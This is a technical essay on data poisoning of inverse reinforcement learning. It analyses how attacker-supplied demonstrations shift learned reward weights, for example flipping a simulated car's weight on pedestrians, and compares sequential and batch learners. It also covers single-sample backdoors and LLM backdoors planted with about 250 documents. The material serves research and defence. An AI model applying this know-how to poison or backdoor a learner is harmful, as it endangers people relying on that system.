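Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat teaching and poisoning as the same two-level optimisation problem with different goals. On the lower level, a learner fits a model to whatever data it receives. On the upper level, someone who can predict the result chooses the data to produce the model they want. A teacher does this to help a student master a subject, while an attacker might do it to make a spam filter let their own messages through. Mei and Zhu call this correspondence a "direct mapping from teacher to attacker".

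The mapping also applies to the teaching theorem, because the proof that the weights converge doesn't require the target λ* to be a good one. An attacker can replace it with a harmful vector λ†, and some of the theorem's conditions then become easier to meet. A teacher may need a huge private sample to find a λ* that reproduces an expert's performance, while an attacker can pick a λ† within the cap. The teacher is also limited to showing runs of the expert's policy. An attacker can run any policy, which in the driving simulator makes all of the roughly 20,000 paths available. Attackers rarely need precise weights either, since a car becomes dangerous once the weight on pedestrians has the wrong sign.

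An attacker who can edit the data files directly may need only one demonstration. In the two-action example, a single step of size 1 moves the learner from λ = 4.6 to λ = −4.6 if the demonstration's "safe" feature equals 0.99 − 9.2, or about −8.2. No real episode has such a value, so the attack would work only if the learner accepts feature totals as submitted instead of computing them from the recorded states and actions.

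Unlike in the teaching theorem, the attacker in Mei and Zhu's formulation also starts from an honest dataset and faces either a limit on the number of altered items or a penalty on the size of the alterations. One of their examples uses the number of days Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to the 101 values falls by about a tenth of a day per year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend. When the penalty is the sum of all the changes, the attack with the lowest penalty changes the value for only one year.

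Altering one year can cancel the slope even when the learner fits all its data at once, but the alteration has to be large. For 101 equally spaced years, it takes about 170 extra days of ice in the last year, or 170 fewer in the first. This works because least squares puts no limit on how far one value can pull the line. In MCE-IRL with bounded features, a single demonstration can shift the average only by a bounded amount, so an attacker can't do the same thing without forging the features themselves.

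### Fast learning and bad answers

The teaching theorem is about how quickly a learner reaches a target when every demonstration pushes it there, but the harm from poisoning depends on where the learner ends up when only some demonstrations are bad. A learner can be fast without being easy to poison. For example, Newton's method often minimizes the batch learner's objective g(λ) in far fewer steps than gradient descent because it uses the objective's curvature as well as its slope. The demonstrations' average features determine the minimum, so both methods stop at the same weights and are equally vulnerable to poisoning.

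The two-action example shows the difference between speed and harm numerically. Suppose a learner has seen 1,000 honest demonstrations, 990 safe and 10 risky, and has learned λ = 4.6, so it takes the risky action 1% of the time. An attacker then adds six risky demonstrations.

A sequential learner with step size 1 subtracts its current probability of the safe action from the weight λ after each surprising demonstration. Over six demonstrations, λ falls from 4.6 to 3.6, 2.6, 1.7, 0.85, 0.15 and finally −0.39. The soft policy then takes the risky action 59.5% of the time, and the greedy policy always takes it. Six surprising demonstrations therefore reverse the preference learned from about a hundred expected ones.

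A batch learner given the same six demonstrations weights them like any others. Its dataset then has 990 safe and 16 risky demonstrations, so λ = ln(990/16) ≈ 4.1, and the chance of a risky action rises from 1% to 1.6%. To make this learner prefer the risky action, the attacker would have to add 981 risky demonstrations, almost half of the resulting dataset.

Both learners use the MCE-IRL gradient and start from the same weight, but the sequential learner used each of the 990 safe demonstrations once and then discarded it. The batch learner includes all of them in every gradient it computes, and they pull it back harder as λ falls.

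### What shrinking steps do

The usual remedy for an overly sensitive sequential learner is to reduce the step size as demonstrations accumulate. With a step size of 100/t, capped at 1, where t is the number of demonstrations seen so far, the learner responds to a small disturbance near λ = 4.6 about as strongly as the batch learner does. With a step size of 1/t, it hardly responds.

| Learner at λ = 4.6 after 1,000 honest demonstrations | λ after six risky ones | Chance of risky action | Risky demonstrations needed to reverse the preference |
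|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, step size 1 | −0.39 | 59.5% | 6 |
| Sequential, step size 100/t | 4.0 | 1.8% | about 58 |
| Sequential, step size 1/t | 4.59 | 1.0% | about 265,000 |
| Batch | 4.1 | 1.6% | 981 |

The same effect slows the teacher in the theorem. With eight features between 0 and 1, one demonstration can move the weights by at most √8 times the step size. At step size 1, moving them a distance of 10 could take as few as four demonstrations. If the step size is 1/t and the learner has already seen 1,000 demonstrations, the same move would take at least 33,000 more, however well the teacher chose them. The theorem's logarithmic rate doesn't hold here because β shrinks with the step size.

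However, very small steps also slow down learning from honest demonstrations. A learner that starts at λ = 0 and uses steps of 1/t does not reach 4.6 in any reasonable time. After 1,000 honest demonstrations, it still takes the risky action about 13% of the time. It is hard to corrupt at that stage mainly because any demonstration, honest or adversarial, changes it very little.

Shrinking steps also give early demonstrations a lasting influence. If the attacker's six risky demonstrations come first and 1,000 honest ones follow, the 1/t learner ends up taking the risky action about 24% of the time instead of 13%. With a step size of 1, six early demonstrations would have almost no effect by the end.

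In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) found a similar pattern in experiments on linear classifiers that take one gradient step per example. Their attacker knows the whole data stream in advance and can alter a limited number of examples anywhere in it. Learners whose step sizes decayed rapidly were more susceptible. So a decaying step size helps against an attacker who arrives late, but it can make the learner more vulnerable to one who is present from the start.

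### How much the order is worth

Six risky demonstrations do the most damage to the step-size-1 learner if its owner deploys the policy right after them. If honest demonstrations resume before deployment, the learner recovers quickly. After one safe demonstration, the safe action is again more likely than the risky one. The chance of a risky action falls to 10% after ten safe demonstrations and to 2% after about fifty.

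There is an exact limit on what the attacker can gain by timing. Adding up the learner's updates over any stretch of the stream, with step size 1 and λ never reaching its cap, gives

sum of P(risky) over the stretch = number of risky demonstrations + λ(end) − λ(start)

Over the six poisoned demonstrations, the left side is about 1.0 and λ falls by about 5.0, which together account for the six. Most of the damage comes later, while λ climbs back. Over a long stream the last two terms become negligible, so the soft policy's average rate of risky actions equals the rate in the demonstrations, whatever their order. The attacker can decide when the risky behaviour happens but cannot raise the total. The same sum works for any linear reward with a constant step size, so in those cases the learner's average features over time must match the demonstrated ones.

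The attacker's goal therefore matters. Wang and Chaudhuri distinguish a "semi-online" attacker, who cares only about the model at the end of training, from a "fully online" one, who wants to do damage throughout. They found the semi-online setting more vulnerable, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. One of their attacks searches for the best block of consecutive examples to alter. Another alters a group of examples at the start, then makes its remaining changes at regular intervals to keep the effect from fading. Attackers who took the order of the data into account did significantly more damage than those who ignored it.

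Those attackers know every future example, which is a strong assumption. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) points this out, notes that some other online attacks need heavy computation, and gives its own attacker a random tenth of the positions in the stream. In the two-action example, if an attacker fills a random tenth of the stream with risky demonstrations, the learner with step size 1 takes the risky action 10.9% of the time on average. However, its weight fluctuates around 2.1, and from there three risky demonstrations in a row make it prefer the risky action. Such a run occurs by chance about once in 900 demonstrations. An attacker who cannot control the order can therefore still succeed if the owner happens to stop training while the learner prefers the risky action.

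### How much the attacker has to know

OmniTeacher reads the learner's weights before choosing each demonstration. The attacker in the six-demonstration example doesn't need to, since it shows the same demonstration six times. Knowing the learner's state is more useful in a task with many features, because a demonstration that pushes one weight the right way may push others the wrong way. Research on online poisoning suggests that an attacker can succeed with considerably less information about the learner than OmniTeacher has.

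Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attack as a Markov decision process. The state is the learner's current model together with the next honest example, and the action is the altered example that the attacker passes on. Each step carries a penalty that combines the size of the alteration with the model's distance from the attacker's goal. The attacker knows the learner's starting model and update rule, but not the future data or the distribution they come from. It estimates the distribution from the examples so far, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again.

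Zhang and colleagues bound how much this ignorance hurts the attacker. When the honest examples come from a finite set, the gap between this attacker's performance and a fully informed attacker's shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of examples observed. Observing a hundred times as many examples therefore cuts the bound to a tenth. A second version of the attack, based on reinforcement learning, doesn't require knowing the learner's update rule either. Keeping the algorithm secret is therefore a weak defence for a learner that updates on a stream of data, although none of these results concerns IRL.

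Looking far ahead may not be necessary. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, compared an attacker that considers only the learner's next update with a clairvoyant one that knows the entire future stream. The short-sighted attack was about as effective once the attacker had tuned how much weight to give to the next step. (Zhang and colleagues had found that an untuned greedy rule from the teaching literature performed poorly.)

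Margiotta and colleagues also solved a simple case exactly, and the solution supports the distinction between speed and harm. A linear learner receives batches of examples and an attacker changes their labels. The attacker mixes each true label with the label it would prefer, and pays a cost C for larger changes. With very large batches, the learner settles at a fixed point between the true function and the attacker's, having moved a fraction

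1/(C + 1)

of the way. The learner's step size doesn't appear in this formula. In this limit, a learner with larger steps gets there sooner but goes no further.

If the attacker wants every label reversed, the learner's accuracy is perfect while C is above 1 and zero once C falls below 1, because the learner has then crossed the halfway point and every prediction changes sign. A greedy policy changes similarly abruptly in the two-action example at λ = 0. Logistic regression on images of handwritten ones and sevens also lost accuracy suddenly, at roughly the predicted attack strength.

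Small batches help the attacker in this model. At C = 1, the learner moves halfway to the attacker's function with very large batches, about 55% of the way with batches of ten examples and 75% with batches of one. The learner in the teaching theorem updates on one demonstration at a time, so it might be more vulnerable than a learner that averages over many. But these figures assume that the attacker can alter every label in every batch, and the attacker of Zhang and colleagues can likewise alter each example as it arrives. An attacker who controls only 5% of the demonstrations has less power. Margiotta and colleagues separately explore attacks on only a fraction of the labels in each batch.

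An attacker who watches the learner can still gain an advantage that standard guarantees don't cover. Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, note that most certified limits on poisoning damage assume an attacker who alters the dataset once, before training. With models trained on human feedback in mind, they develop certified limits for attackers who react during training. This distinction doesn't matter for a batch MCE-IRL learner with a fixed dataset, because its final weights don't depend on the path it took to reach them.

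### The argument that efficient learning protects

A later conjecture about classification implies nearly the opposite of the 2019 inference, which treats fast learning as a weakness. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose that if the most data-efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of size N. They also show that defences that train models on separate parts of the data and have them vote come within a constant factor of this limit, if they use the most data-efficient learner. Such a defence can therefore withstand more poison when the task requires fewer examples.

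Learning and poisoning depend on the same quantity. For two possible worlds in which the right prediction differs, let Δ be the total variation distance between the data they generate, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/Δ examples to tell the worlds apart. An attacker has to change a fraction Δ of the examples, on average, to make data from one world look exactly like data from the other. The smaller Δ is, the more examples the learner needs and the smaller the share the attacker has to change.

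The two-action task is about as easy as a task can be, because a single honest demonstration shows the preferred action with 99% probability. So n is 1, and the batch learner indeed tolerates a poisoned share of nearly one half. In a harder task, only 10 of 1,000 drives might pass a pedestrian, with all 10 drivers keeping their distance. A learner would then need roughly a hundred random drives to see this choice once, and about ten poisoned drives would be enough to outweigh the honest evidence on it.

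The formal conjecture covers classification, one test input at a time. It assumes that the clean examples are independent draws from one distribution, which the attacker knows, and that the attacker can both insert and remove examples. The learner must be "plausible", which excludes learners that give a fixed answer regardless of the data. Wang and colleagues prove the conjecture for three artificial tasks: matching k inputs to k labels one to one, memorising unrelated labels, and separating Gaussian clusters of equal spread. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, they changed the training procedure so that their models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, and the number of poisoned images that the voting defence provably tolerated roughly doubled. That result is useful in practice but supports the conjecture only weakly, because the defence can use twice as many voters when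 each needs half the data, and the result doesn't show that no better defence exists.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the general conjecture since. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates attackers who want to spoil predictions in general, because one set of poisoned examples may not affect many different test inputs at once. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) proves a related lower bound for a class of models with VC dimension d, a measure of the variety of patterns the class can fit. If the poisoned share δ is below 1/d, then for every learner there is some distribution on which targeted poisoning adds error on the order of √(dδ). The data a class needs grows with d, so the critical share, about 1/d, is again roughly the inverse of the data requirement. The bound also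 shows that, in the worst case, poisoning does considerable damage well below that share.

Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't follow that the learner in the teaching theorem is safe. The n in the conjecture is a number of random examples, which can be very different from the number needed in the theorem, where an informed teacher picks the examples for one particular learner. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a learner that estimates a Gaussian distribution by computing the mean and covariance of its data. A teacher can convey a two-dimensional distribution exactly with three points at the corners of a suitable triangle. Three random points would give a very poor estimate, and no finite random sample is likely to give an exact one. The teacher's three points work because the learner sees nothing else, and they would change the estimate very little if they were mixed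 into a thousand honest points.

For the same reason, a short lesson is no evidence that the task has a small n. In the earlier worked example, 36 demonstrations sufficed with an ideal teacher and about 920,000 with random sampling, and n is closer to the random-sampling figure. The conjecture also concerns the best possible defence, whereas plain MCE-IRL has no defence because it averages whatever it receives. So the theorem does not establish that the task is easy to poison, and even combined with the conjecture, it is not evidence that the learner is robust.

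### When a few demonstrations are enough for a batch learner

The batch learner needed 981 risky demonstrations to reverse its preference because it had 990 safe ones about the same choice. If the honest data don't cover a choice, a single demonstration can decide it. Suppose one poisoned drive begins in a situation that no honest drive includes, such as a road with an unusual sign, and a separate feature records the risky action there. If the learner takes its starting states from the data, it matches the averages by always taking the risky action at that sign. It raises the weight on the new feature to the cap, and its behaviour elsewhere stays the same.

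This is the IRL version of a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour only when a certain trigger is present. In *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove that an attacker without complete knowledge can use one poisoned example to plant a backdoor in linear regression, linear classification and small two-layer neural networks.

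Large language models show something similar, though they need more than one example. Davies and Gal (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report joint work in which as few as 250 malicious documents created a backdoor. The same number was enough for a model with 600 million parameters and for the largest, with 13 billion, which trained on over 20 times as much data. A plausible explanation is that extra honest data dilute the poison without contradicting it, since ordinary text doesn't contain the trigger. For this kind of attack, the relevant measure of danger is the poisoned share of the demonstrations that bear on the same choice, rather than of the whole dataset.

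### Which learners the inference fits

Kamalaruban and colleagues' conclusion holds for a learner like the one they analysed if an attacker can supply several demonstrations in a row while the learner's steps are still large, and someone uses the resulting policy before honest demonstrations have corrected it. A household robot that adjusts its reward after every correction from whoever is in the room could fit this description. To do serious harm, the attacker would not need to know the weights, as the teacher does, or match the extreme precision in the theorem.

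Their wording is too broad because it covers "the MCE-IRL learner" in general. A batch learner has the same gradient and soft policy, but the theorem gives no reason to think that a small share of poisoned demonstrations will move its solution far. Its weaknesses come from choices for which there is little or no honest evidence, and it would have them however slowly it converged.

How easily an attacker can steer a design between the batch and sequential learners depends on how many past demonstrations it uses. A learner that refits its reward every night to all the demonstrations it has ever received behaves like the batch learner, and an attacker who controls one day's data controls only that day's share of the total. If it refits to only the latest 11 demonstrations, six risky ones form a majority, and it is as easy to reverse as the sequential learner with step size 1.

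## How much damage can a given share of poisoned demonstrations do?

A batch learner with a linear reward uses only the average features of its demonstrations, so an attacker who supplies a share δ of the demonstrations determines a share δ of that average. If the owner runs the learned soft policy in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded, the loss is also proportional to δ, and a short proof bounds it. The bound can fail if the owner trains a new policy to maximise the learned reward or uses the reward in a different environment.

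### The loss from matching mixed features

Let w be the weights of the true reward, which the learner never sees. After poisoning, MCE-IRL matches the mixed average described earlier:

μ(learned) = (1 − δ) · μ(honest) + δ · μ(poisoned)

The value of a policy is w·μ. Taking the product of both sides with w gives the central theoretical result of Alipanah's thesis:

value(learned) = (1 − δ) · value(honest) + δ · value(poisoned)

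The attacker cannot change the first term. To do the most harm, it only has to find the policy with the lowest true value among those that satisfy the similarity bound, and it doesn't need to simulate the learner. Alipanah uses the theorem to justify designing attacks this way.

Subtracting the learned value from the honest one gives the loss. The product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

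loss = δ · w·(μ(honest) − μ(poisoned)) ≤ δ · r · ‖w‖

Suppose that only stone, other cars and pedestrians matter in the driving simulator, with the weights given earlier (−1, −5 and −10), so ‖w‖ is about 11.2. An attacker supplies 5% of the drives, and in these the car spends an extra tenth of its time in cells with pedestrians. With r = 0.1, the loss can be at most 0.056 per step, and the actual loss is 0.05. The attack comes close to the limit because it changes the feature with the largest weight.

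The proof assumes only that the learner's policy reproduces the average features, so it applies to MCE-IRL even in a random environment. (Alipanah calls the target MaxEnt IRL, but the algorithm in the thesis averages over next states inside the soft Bellman equations, which is the causal version.)

Bounded features limit how far one demonstration can move the average. If the learner reads speeds from a file without checking them, this limit disappears, and no share of poisoned demonstrations above zero is safe. For example, one recording in a thousand with a speed of a million moves the average by a thousand.

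The poisoned recordings must also be a fair sample of some policy's runs. A mixture of two policies is always achievable, since an agent could follow the attacker's policy with probability δ and the honest one otherwise, but there may be no policy that produces a selection of lucky runs. For example, suppose one feature records taking the shortcut that ends in a bad state half the time, and another records reaching the bad state. An attacker who submits only successful runs makes the shortcut look risk-free. No policy can match that, so the learner's weights grow until they reach their cap.

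The mixture theorem covers only feature matching. Programs that maximise the likelihood of the recorded actions treat chance outcomes differently. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) traces this to an extra term that appears in the likelihood objective at each step when transitions are random. The term is the difference between the value of the state that followed and the value expected beforehand.

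### Which behaviour an attacker can reach

The mixing equation can also be solved for the attacker's features. To give the learner a policy with feature expectations μ(target), the attacker needs

μ(poisoned) = μ(honest) + (μ(target) − μ(honest)) / δ

If an attacker controls 10% of the demonstrations, their average features must differ from the honest average by ten times as much as the target's features do. If no policy in the environment can produce such features, the attacker cannot reach the target. In the two-action example, reducing the safe choice from 99% to 50% with a 10% share would require demonstrations whose "safe" feature averages −3.91, but the lowest possible value is 0.

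A comparable test exists for attacks on ordinary reinforcement learning. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who alters the rewards an agent receives while it learns. It assumes a linear MDP, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in the features. The attacker uses convex optimisation to look for altered reward weights that leave the reward of every target action unchanged but make each target action better than its alternatives by some margin.

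If the largest achievable margin is positive, the attacker can force the target policy with a total change to the rewards that becomes negligible relative to the number of episodes, because the attacker rarely needs to change a reward once the agent has adopted that policy. If the margin is zero or negative, the task is "intrinsically robust", and an attacker can't force the target policy with so small a change, even on a standard algorithm without defences. This can happen in a one-step task when a rival action's features are a combination of the target actions' features, because the attacker then can't change the rival action's reward while keeping the target actions' rewards fixed.

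In both kinds of attack, what an attacker can achieve depends partly on features of the task, whatever the algorithm. An attacker who changes rewards can intervene in any episode, but larger changes use up more of the attack budget, while an attacker who poisons demonstrations controls a fixed share of the data.

### How far the reward weights move

The soft policy's features move in proportion to δ, but the weights behind them can move much further. If poisoning shifts the demonstrated average slightly, λ has to move until the soft policy matches it again. Let H be the matrix of rates at which each feature expectation changes with each weight. To first order,

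Δλ ≈ H⁻¹ · δ · (μ(poisoned) − μ(honest))

H is also the curvature of the learner's objective g. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state and no discounting, H is the covariance matrix of the feature totals, which measures how much each total varies from run to run and how much the totals vary together. In a random environment, H includes only the variation caused by the agent's own choices.

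Because the formula contains the inverse of H, features that rarely vary have the most sensitive weights. In the two-action example, H is P(safe) · P(risky), which is 0.0099 when demonstrators choose safe 99% of the time and 0.25 when they are evenly split. Replacing 0.1% of the demonstrations with risky ones lowers λ by about 0.095 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. The drop is larger in the first case because the few risky demonstrations determine how large the weight is.

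The formula is accurate only for small changes. With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, it predicts that λ falls by 10, but λ falls by only 2.5, from 4.6 to 2.1, because the curvature increases as the choices become less one-sided. The soft policy's probability of making the safe choice falls from 0.99 to 0.891, exactly as the mixture theorem predicts.

Correlated features also make the weights more sensitive. Suppose grass and pedestrians nearly always appear on the same roads, so that both feature totals have a variance of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.98. Raising both averages by 0.001 changes each weight by 0.005. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.001 changes each weight by 0.5, about a hundred times as much. The similarity bound is the same for both shifts because they have the same length.

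Statisticians call the rate at which an estimate changes per unit of contamination its influence function. For a single demonstration ξ mixed into honest data, it is the limit of Δλ/δ as δ goes to zero:

influence(ξ) = H⁻¹ · (μ(ξ) − μ(honest))

In the two-action example with 99% safe demonstrations, a risky one has an influence of −100 and a safe one about +1. Adding one risky demonstration to a thousand honest ones therefore lowers λ by roughly 0.1. The influence is finite whenever the features are bounded and H can be inverted. If a feature never varies in the honest data, as with the unusual road sign described earlier, H has no inverse and a single demonstration can push that feature's weight to its cap.

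*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related problem for a method that recovers the reward from the observed frequency of each action. Even small errors in those frequencies can destroy structure in the recovered reward, such as sparsity. The reward depends on the logarithms of the action probabilities, and a small error in a probability near zero changes its logarithm a lot.

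Adding the penalty (c/2)‖λ‖² to the learner's objective limits the weights' sensitivity to poisoning. It makes the curvature at least c in every direction, so poisoning can move the weights by at most δ·r/c. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves a similar bound for any strongly convex penalty. The error in the reward is at most the error in the occupancy measure divided by the penalty's convexity constant.

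The penalty can make the weights more stable without improving behaviour. In the two-action example, 10% poisoning moves λ from 4.6 to 2.1 without the penalty, and from 3.1 to 1.9 with c = 0.01. But with the penalty, the soft policy learned from poisoned data takes the risky action 13% of the time, compared with 11% without it. Even when learned from clean data, the penalised policy takes the risky action 4% of the time.

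Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem if the poisoned share stays the same. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights, measured so that directions with little curvature count for less, falls in proportion to 1/n for n demonstrations. Their guarantee holds even if no reward in the learner's class explains the demonstrator. But if some of the demonstrations are poisoned, the learner converges to the best fit to the mixture. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves convergence rates, for a method that picks out a unique reward by least squares. It likewise assumes that a single expert policy produced the data.

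Among 1,000 honest two-action demonstrations, the fraction of safe ones typically varies by about 0.003 through chance alone, and three poisoned demonstrations shift it by the same amount. Among 100,000, about 32 poisoned demonstrations are enough to match this sampling noise. The number needed grows only with the square root of the dataset's size, so the share needed shrinks as the dataset grows.

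### When the owner maximises the learned reward

Many owners train a new policy to maximize the learned reward instead of running the soft policy. Alipanah does the same in the thesis's experiments. The new policy need not match the mixed features, so the mixture theorem no longer applies.

In the two-action example, the greedy policy depends only on the sign of λ. Poisoning 10% of the demonstrations does it no harm at all, since λ is still positive at 2.1. The choice reverses when fewer than half of the mixed demonstrations are safe. If a fraction p of the honest ones are safe and the attacker's are all risky, this happens when

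δ > 1 − 1/(2p)

For p = 0.99 the threshold is 49.5%. If honest demonstrators choose the safe action only 60% of the time, it is 16.7%.

This threshold is a kind of breakdown point, the smallest share of contamination that can make an estimate fail completely. In classical statistics, failure means the attacker can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The average of an unbounded quantity has a breakdown point of zero, and the median has one of 50%. An average of bounded features can't move arbitrarily far, so it is more useful here to define failure as reversing the greedy choice.

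| Honest demonstrations that are safe | λ before poisoning | λ with 10% poisoned | Influence of a risky demonstration on λ | Share that reverses the greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 2.2 | −1,000 | 49.9% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 2.1 | −100 | 49.5% |
| 90% | 2.2 | 1.4 | −10 | 44.4% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.16 | −2.5 | 16.7% |
| 51% | 0.04 | −0.16 | −2.0 | 2.0% |

Influence and breakdown point give opposite rankings of how vulnerable these cases are to poisoning. Where demonstrators nearly always agree, a little poison changes the weight λ a lot but rarely changes the greedy decision. Where they are almost evenly divided, λ barely changes, but it starts so close to zero that even a small change reverses its sign and so the greedy decision. An owner who monitored only the size of the change in λ would overlook the cases where the decision is easiest to change.

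Once the choice has reversed, the loss can be far larger than the mixture bound. Suppose the safe action is worth 1, honest demonstrators choose it 60% of the time, and the attacker supplies 20% of the demonstrations. The soft policy's probability of choosing the safe action falls from 0.60 to 0.48, a loss of 0.12, which equals the bound. The greedy policy's return falls from 1 to 0.

The similarity bound protects clear preferences much better than close ones. With r = 0.1, the attacker can't reverse the 60% preference even if they supply every demonstration, but they can reverse the 51% preference by supplying slightly more than 10% of them.

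In longer tasks, a single reversed choice can lead the agent into states that the demonstrations never covered. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) studied large state spaces where the demonstrations cover only a small part, and found that the learned policy's quality was highly sensitive to errors in the estimated feature averages.

There is still a limit on what the greedy policy can lose, but it depends on the error in the weights. Under the learned reward λ, the greedy policy scores at least as well as the truly best policy. It follows that

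w·(μ(best) − μ(greedy)) ≤ ‖w − λ‖ · ‖μ(best) − μ(greedy)‖

If the weights λ would have been correct without the attack, the loss is at most the shift in λ times the distance between the two policies' features. By the first-order formula, that shift is still proportional to δ for small attacks, but H⁻¹ can make the constant very large.

### Using the reward in a new environment

A poisoned reward may work in the environment where it was learned but fail in another. Suppose both actions in the two-action example take the same time, and the learner has inferred a weight of −1 per minute of delay from other choices in the demonstrations. Poisoning 10% of the demonstrations lowers the weight on safety from 4.6 to 2.1, but the greedy policy still chooses the safe action.

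In a new environment, the safe action takes three minutes longer. With the clean weights, it still scores 1.6 higher than the alternative, and the soft policy takes it 83% of the time. With the poisoned weights, it scores 0.9 lower than the alternative, so the soft policy takes it only 29% of the time and the greedy policy never takes it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to measure this amplification. In the paper, the learner chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. The curvature H differs between environments because a weight affects behaviour only where it influences a choice. The measure identifies the direction in which a new environment's curvature is largest relative to the curvature accumulated from earlier demonstrations. The example has only one direction, with a curvature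 of 0.0099 in the old environment and 0.14 in the new one, so the new environment is about 14 times as sensitive to an error in the weight.

In the training environment, the objective has no curvature along some directions, such as potential shaping and changes to the reward in states the agent can't reach, so it doesn't correct wrong weights along them. When transitions are random, chance variation in the recorded features can push the weights in these directions, so before fitting, Villin and colleagues remove the part of the data that causes this.

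An attacker could deliberately create the same bias by submitting only runs with convenient outcomes, and a test in the training environment would not detect it.

Demonstrations from several sufficiently different environments can identify these hidden weights. Villin and colleagues prove transfer guarantees for this setting. If the expert is slightly suboptimal, the guarantees still hold, with an extra error proportional to the expert's shortfall. Poisoned data look much like data from a worse expert, so varied environments might keep the damage on transfer roughly proportional to the size of the attack. That would need a separate proof, because the guarantees don't cover an attacker who chooses which environments to poison.

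Their measure of loss also differs from the one in the mixture theorem. It counts entropy as well as reward, so a policy gets credit for randomness. If the safe action is truly worth 4.6, poisoning 10% of the two-action data lowers the soft policy's plain reward by 0.45, but lowers reward plus entropy by only 0.17. Poisoning 1% lowers them by 0.045 and 0.004. The entropy-based loss shrinks much faster as the poisoned share falls because the honest soft policy maximises reward plus entropy, and small departures from a maximum reduce it only slightly. Plain reward is the better measure for an owner who cares about accidents.

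Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, don't try to bound performance in an unknown environment, because some environments amplify even small differences between two rewards. With a linear reward and bounded features, the inequality for the greedy policy holds in every environment, but it requires every weight to be accurate, including those that can't be inferred from the training environment.

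### When honest behaviour doesn't fit the model

The loss from reversing a choice depends on why the honest demonstrators were divided. MCE-IRL interprets a 60–40 split as near-indifference and gives safety a weight of 0.4. If the drivers were nearly indifferent, the loss is only 0.4. If they cared a great deal but had poor visibility, MCE-IRL's model of their behaviour is wrong and the loss might be ten times as large, yet the attacker would still need only 16.7% of the data.

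Several papers study learners that have a wrong model of the demonstrator, with no attacker. Hong and colleagues assume that the data would identify a unique reward if the learner used the right model, and ask how much error a wrong model can cause in the inferred reward. Their pessimistic result is for tasks with continuous actions. For any dataset and any assumed model, they construct a true demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and for whom every recorded action is the most likely one. The squared error in the inferred reward weights is still more than half the largest possible value. This demonstrator's probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the dataset.

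Hong and colleagues call this construction adversarial, but it isn't a poisoning attack, because they start with a dataset and then fit the worst-case demonstrator to it. They consider such a demonstrator unlikely in practice. Their result still shows that a nearly correct model of behaviour doesn't guarantee accurate weights without further assumptions.

Their optimistic result also assumes that the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward weights, meaning that it curves downward at a rate of at least c everywhere. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and assumed behaviour. In their experiments on gridworlds and a Lunar Lander game, with simulated biases and real human data, small errors in the model also produced only small errors in the reward.

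Poisoned data can violate the concavity assumption even when every honest demonstrator satisfies it. If 10% of recordings always show the risky action, the overall probability of a risky recording levels off near 10% as λ rises. Its logarithm flattens instead of curving downward, so the optimistic result doesn't cover this attack.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how a demonstrator may differ from the standard models without making the inferred reward wrong. They counted two rewards as either equivalent or not. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they instead measure how much two rewards differ, using a distance called STARC. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies in the same order and can be as large as 1. They object to Hong and colleagues' use of distance between parameters,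 because two rewards can have nearly equal parameters and rank policies in opposite orders.

They prove that under any continuous model of behaviour, including MCE, two almost identical policies can come from rewards at nearly the greatest possible distance. In the two-action example, the soft policy chooses safe 50.25% of the time with λ = 0.01 and 49.75% with λ = −0.01. These two values of λ represent opposite preferences, but poisoning about 0.5% of the demonstrations is enough to change the inferred preference from one to the other.

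The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible true reward, since there are always some rewards this close to indifference. A 99% preference may still be robust. An owner worried about poisoning therefore has reason to check how close the important choices are to indifference before relying on a general bound.

Skalse and Abate also show that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities can lead to a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping under one discount factor can rank policies very differently under another. Misjudging how random the demonstrator is overall does not cause this problem, because it only rescales the reward. But if drivers are careless about pedestrians and careful about stones, no single rescaling corrects the inferred weights.

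These results on the discount factor and transitions place no restrictions on the reward function, and Skalse and Abate note that a smaller set of functions might avoid the worst cases. Linear rewards with eight features and capped weights form a much smaller set, but this restriction helps only if the set contains the true reward. In the driving simulator, it no longer did once the value of the high-occupancy lane depended on whether police were present.

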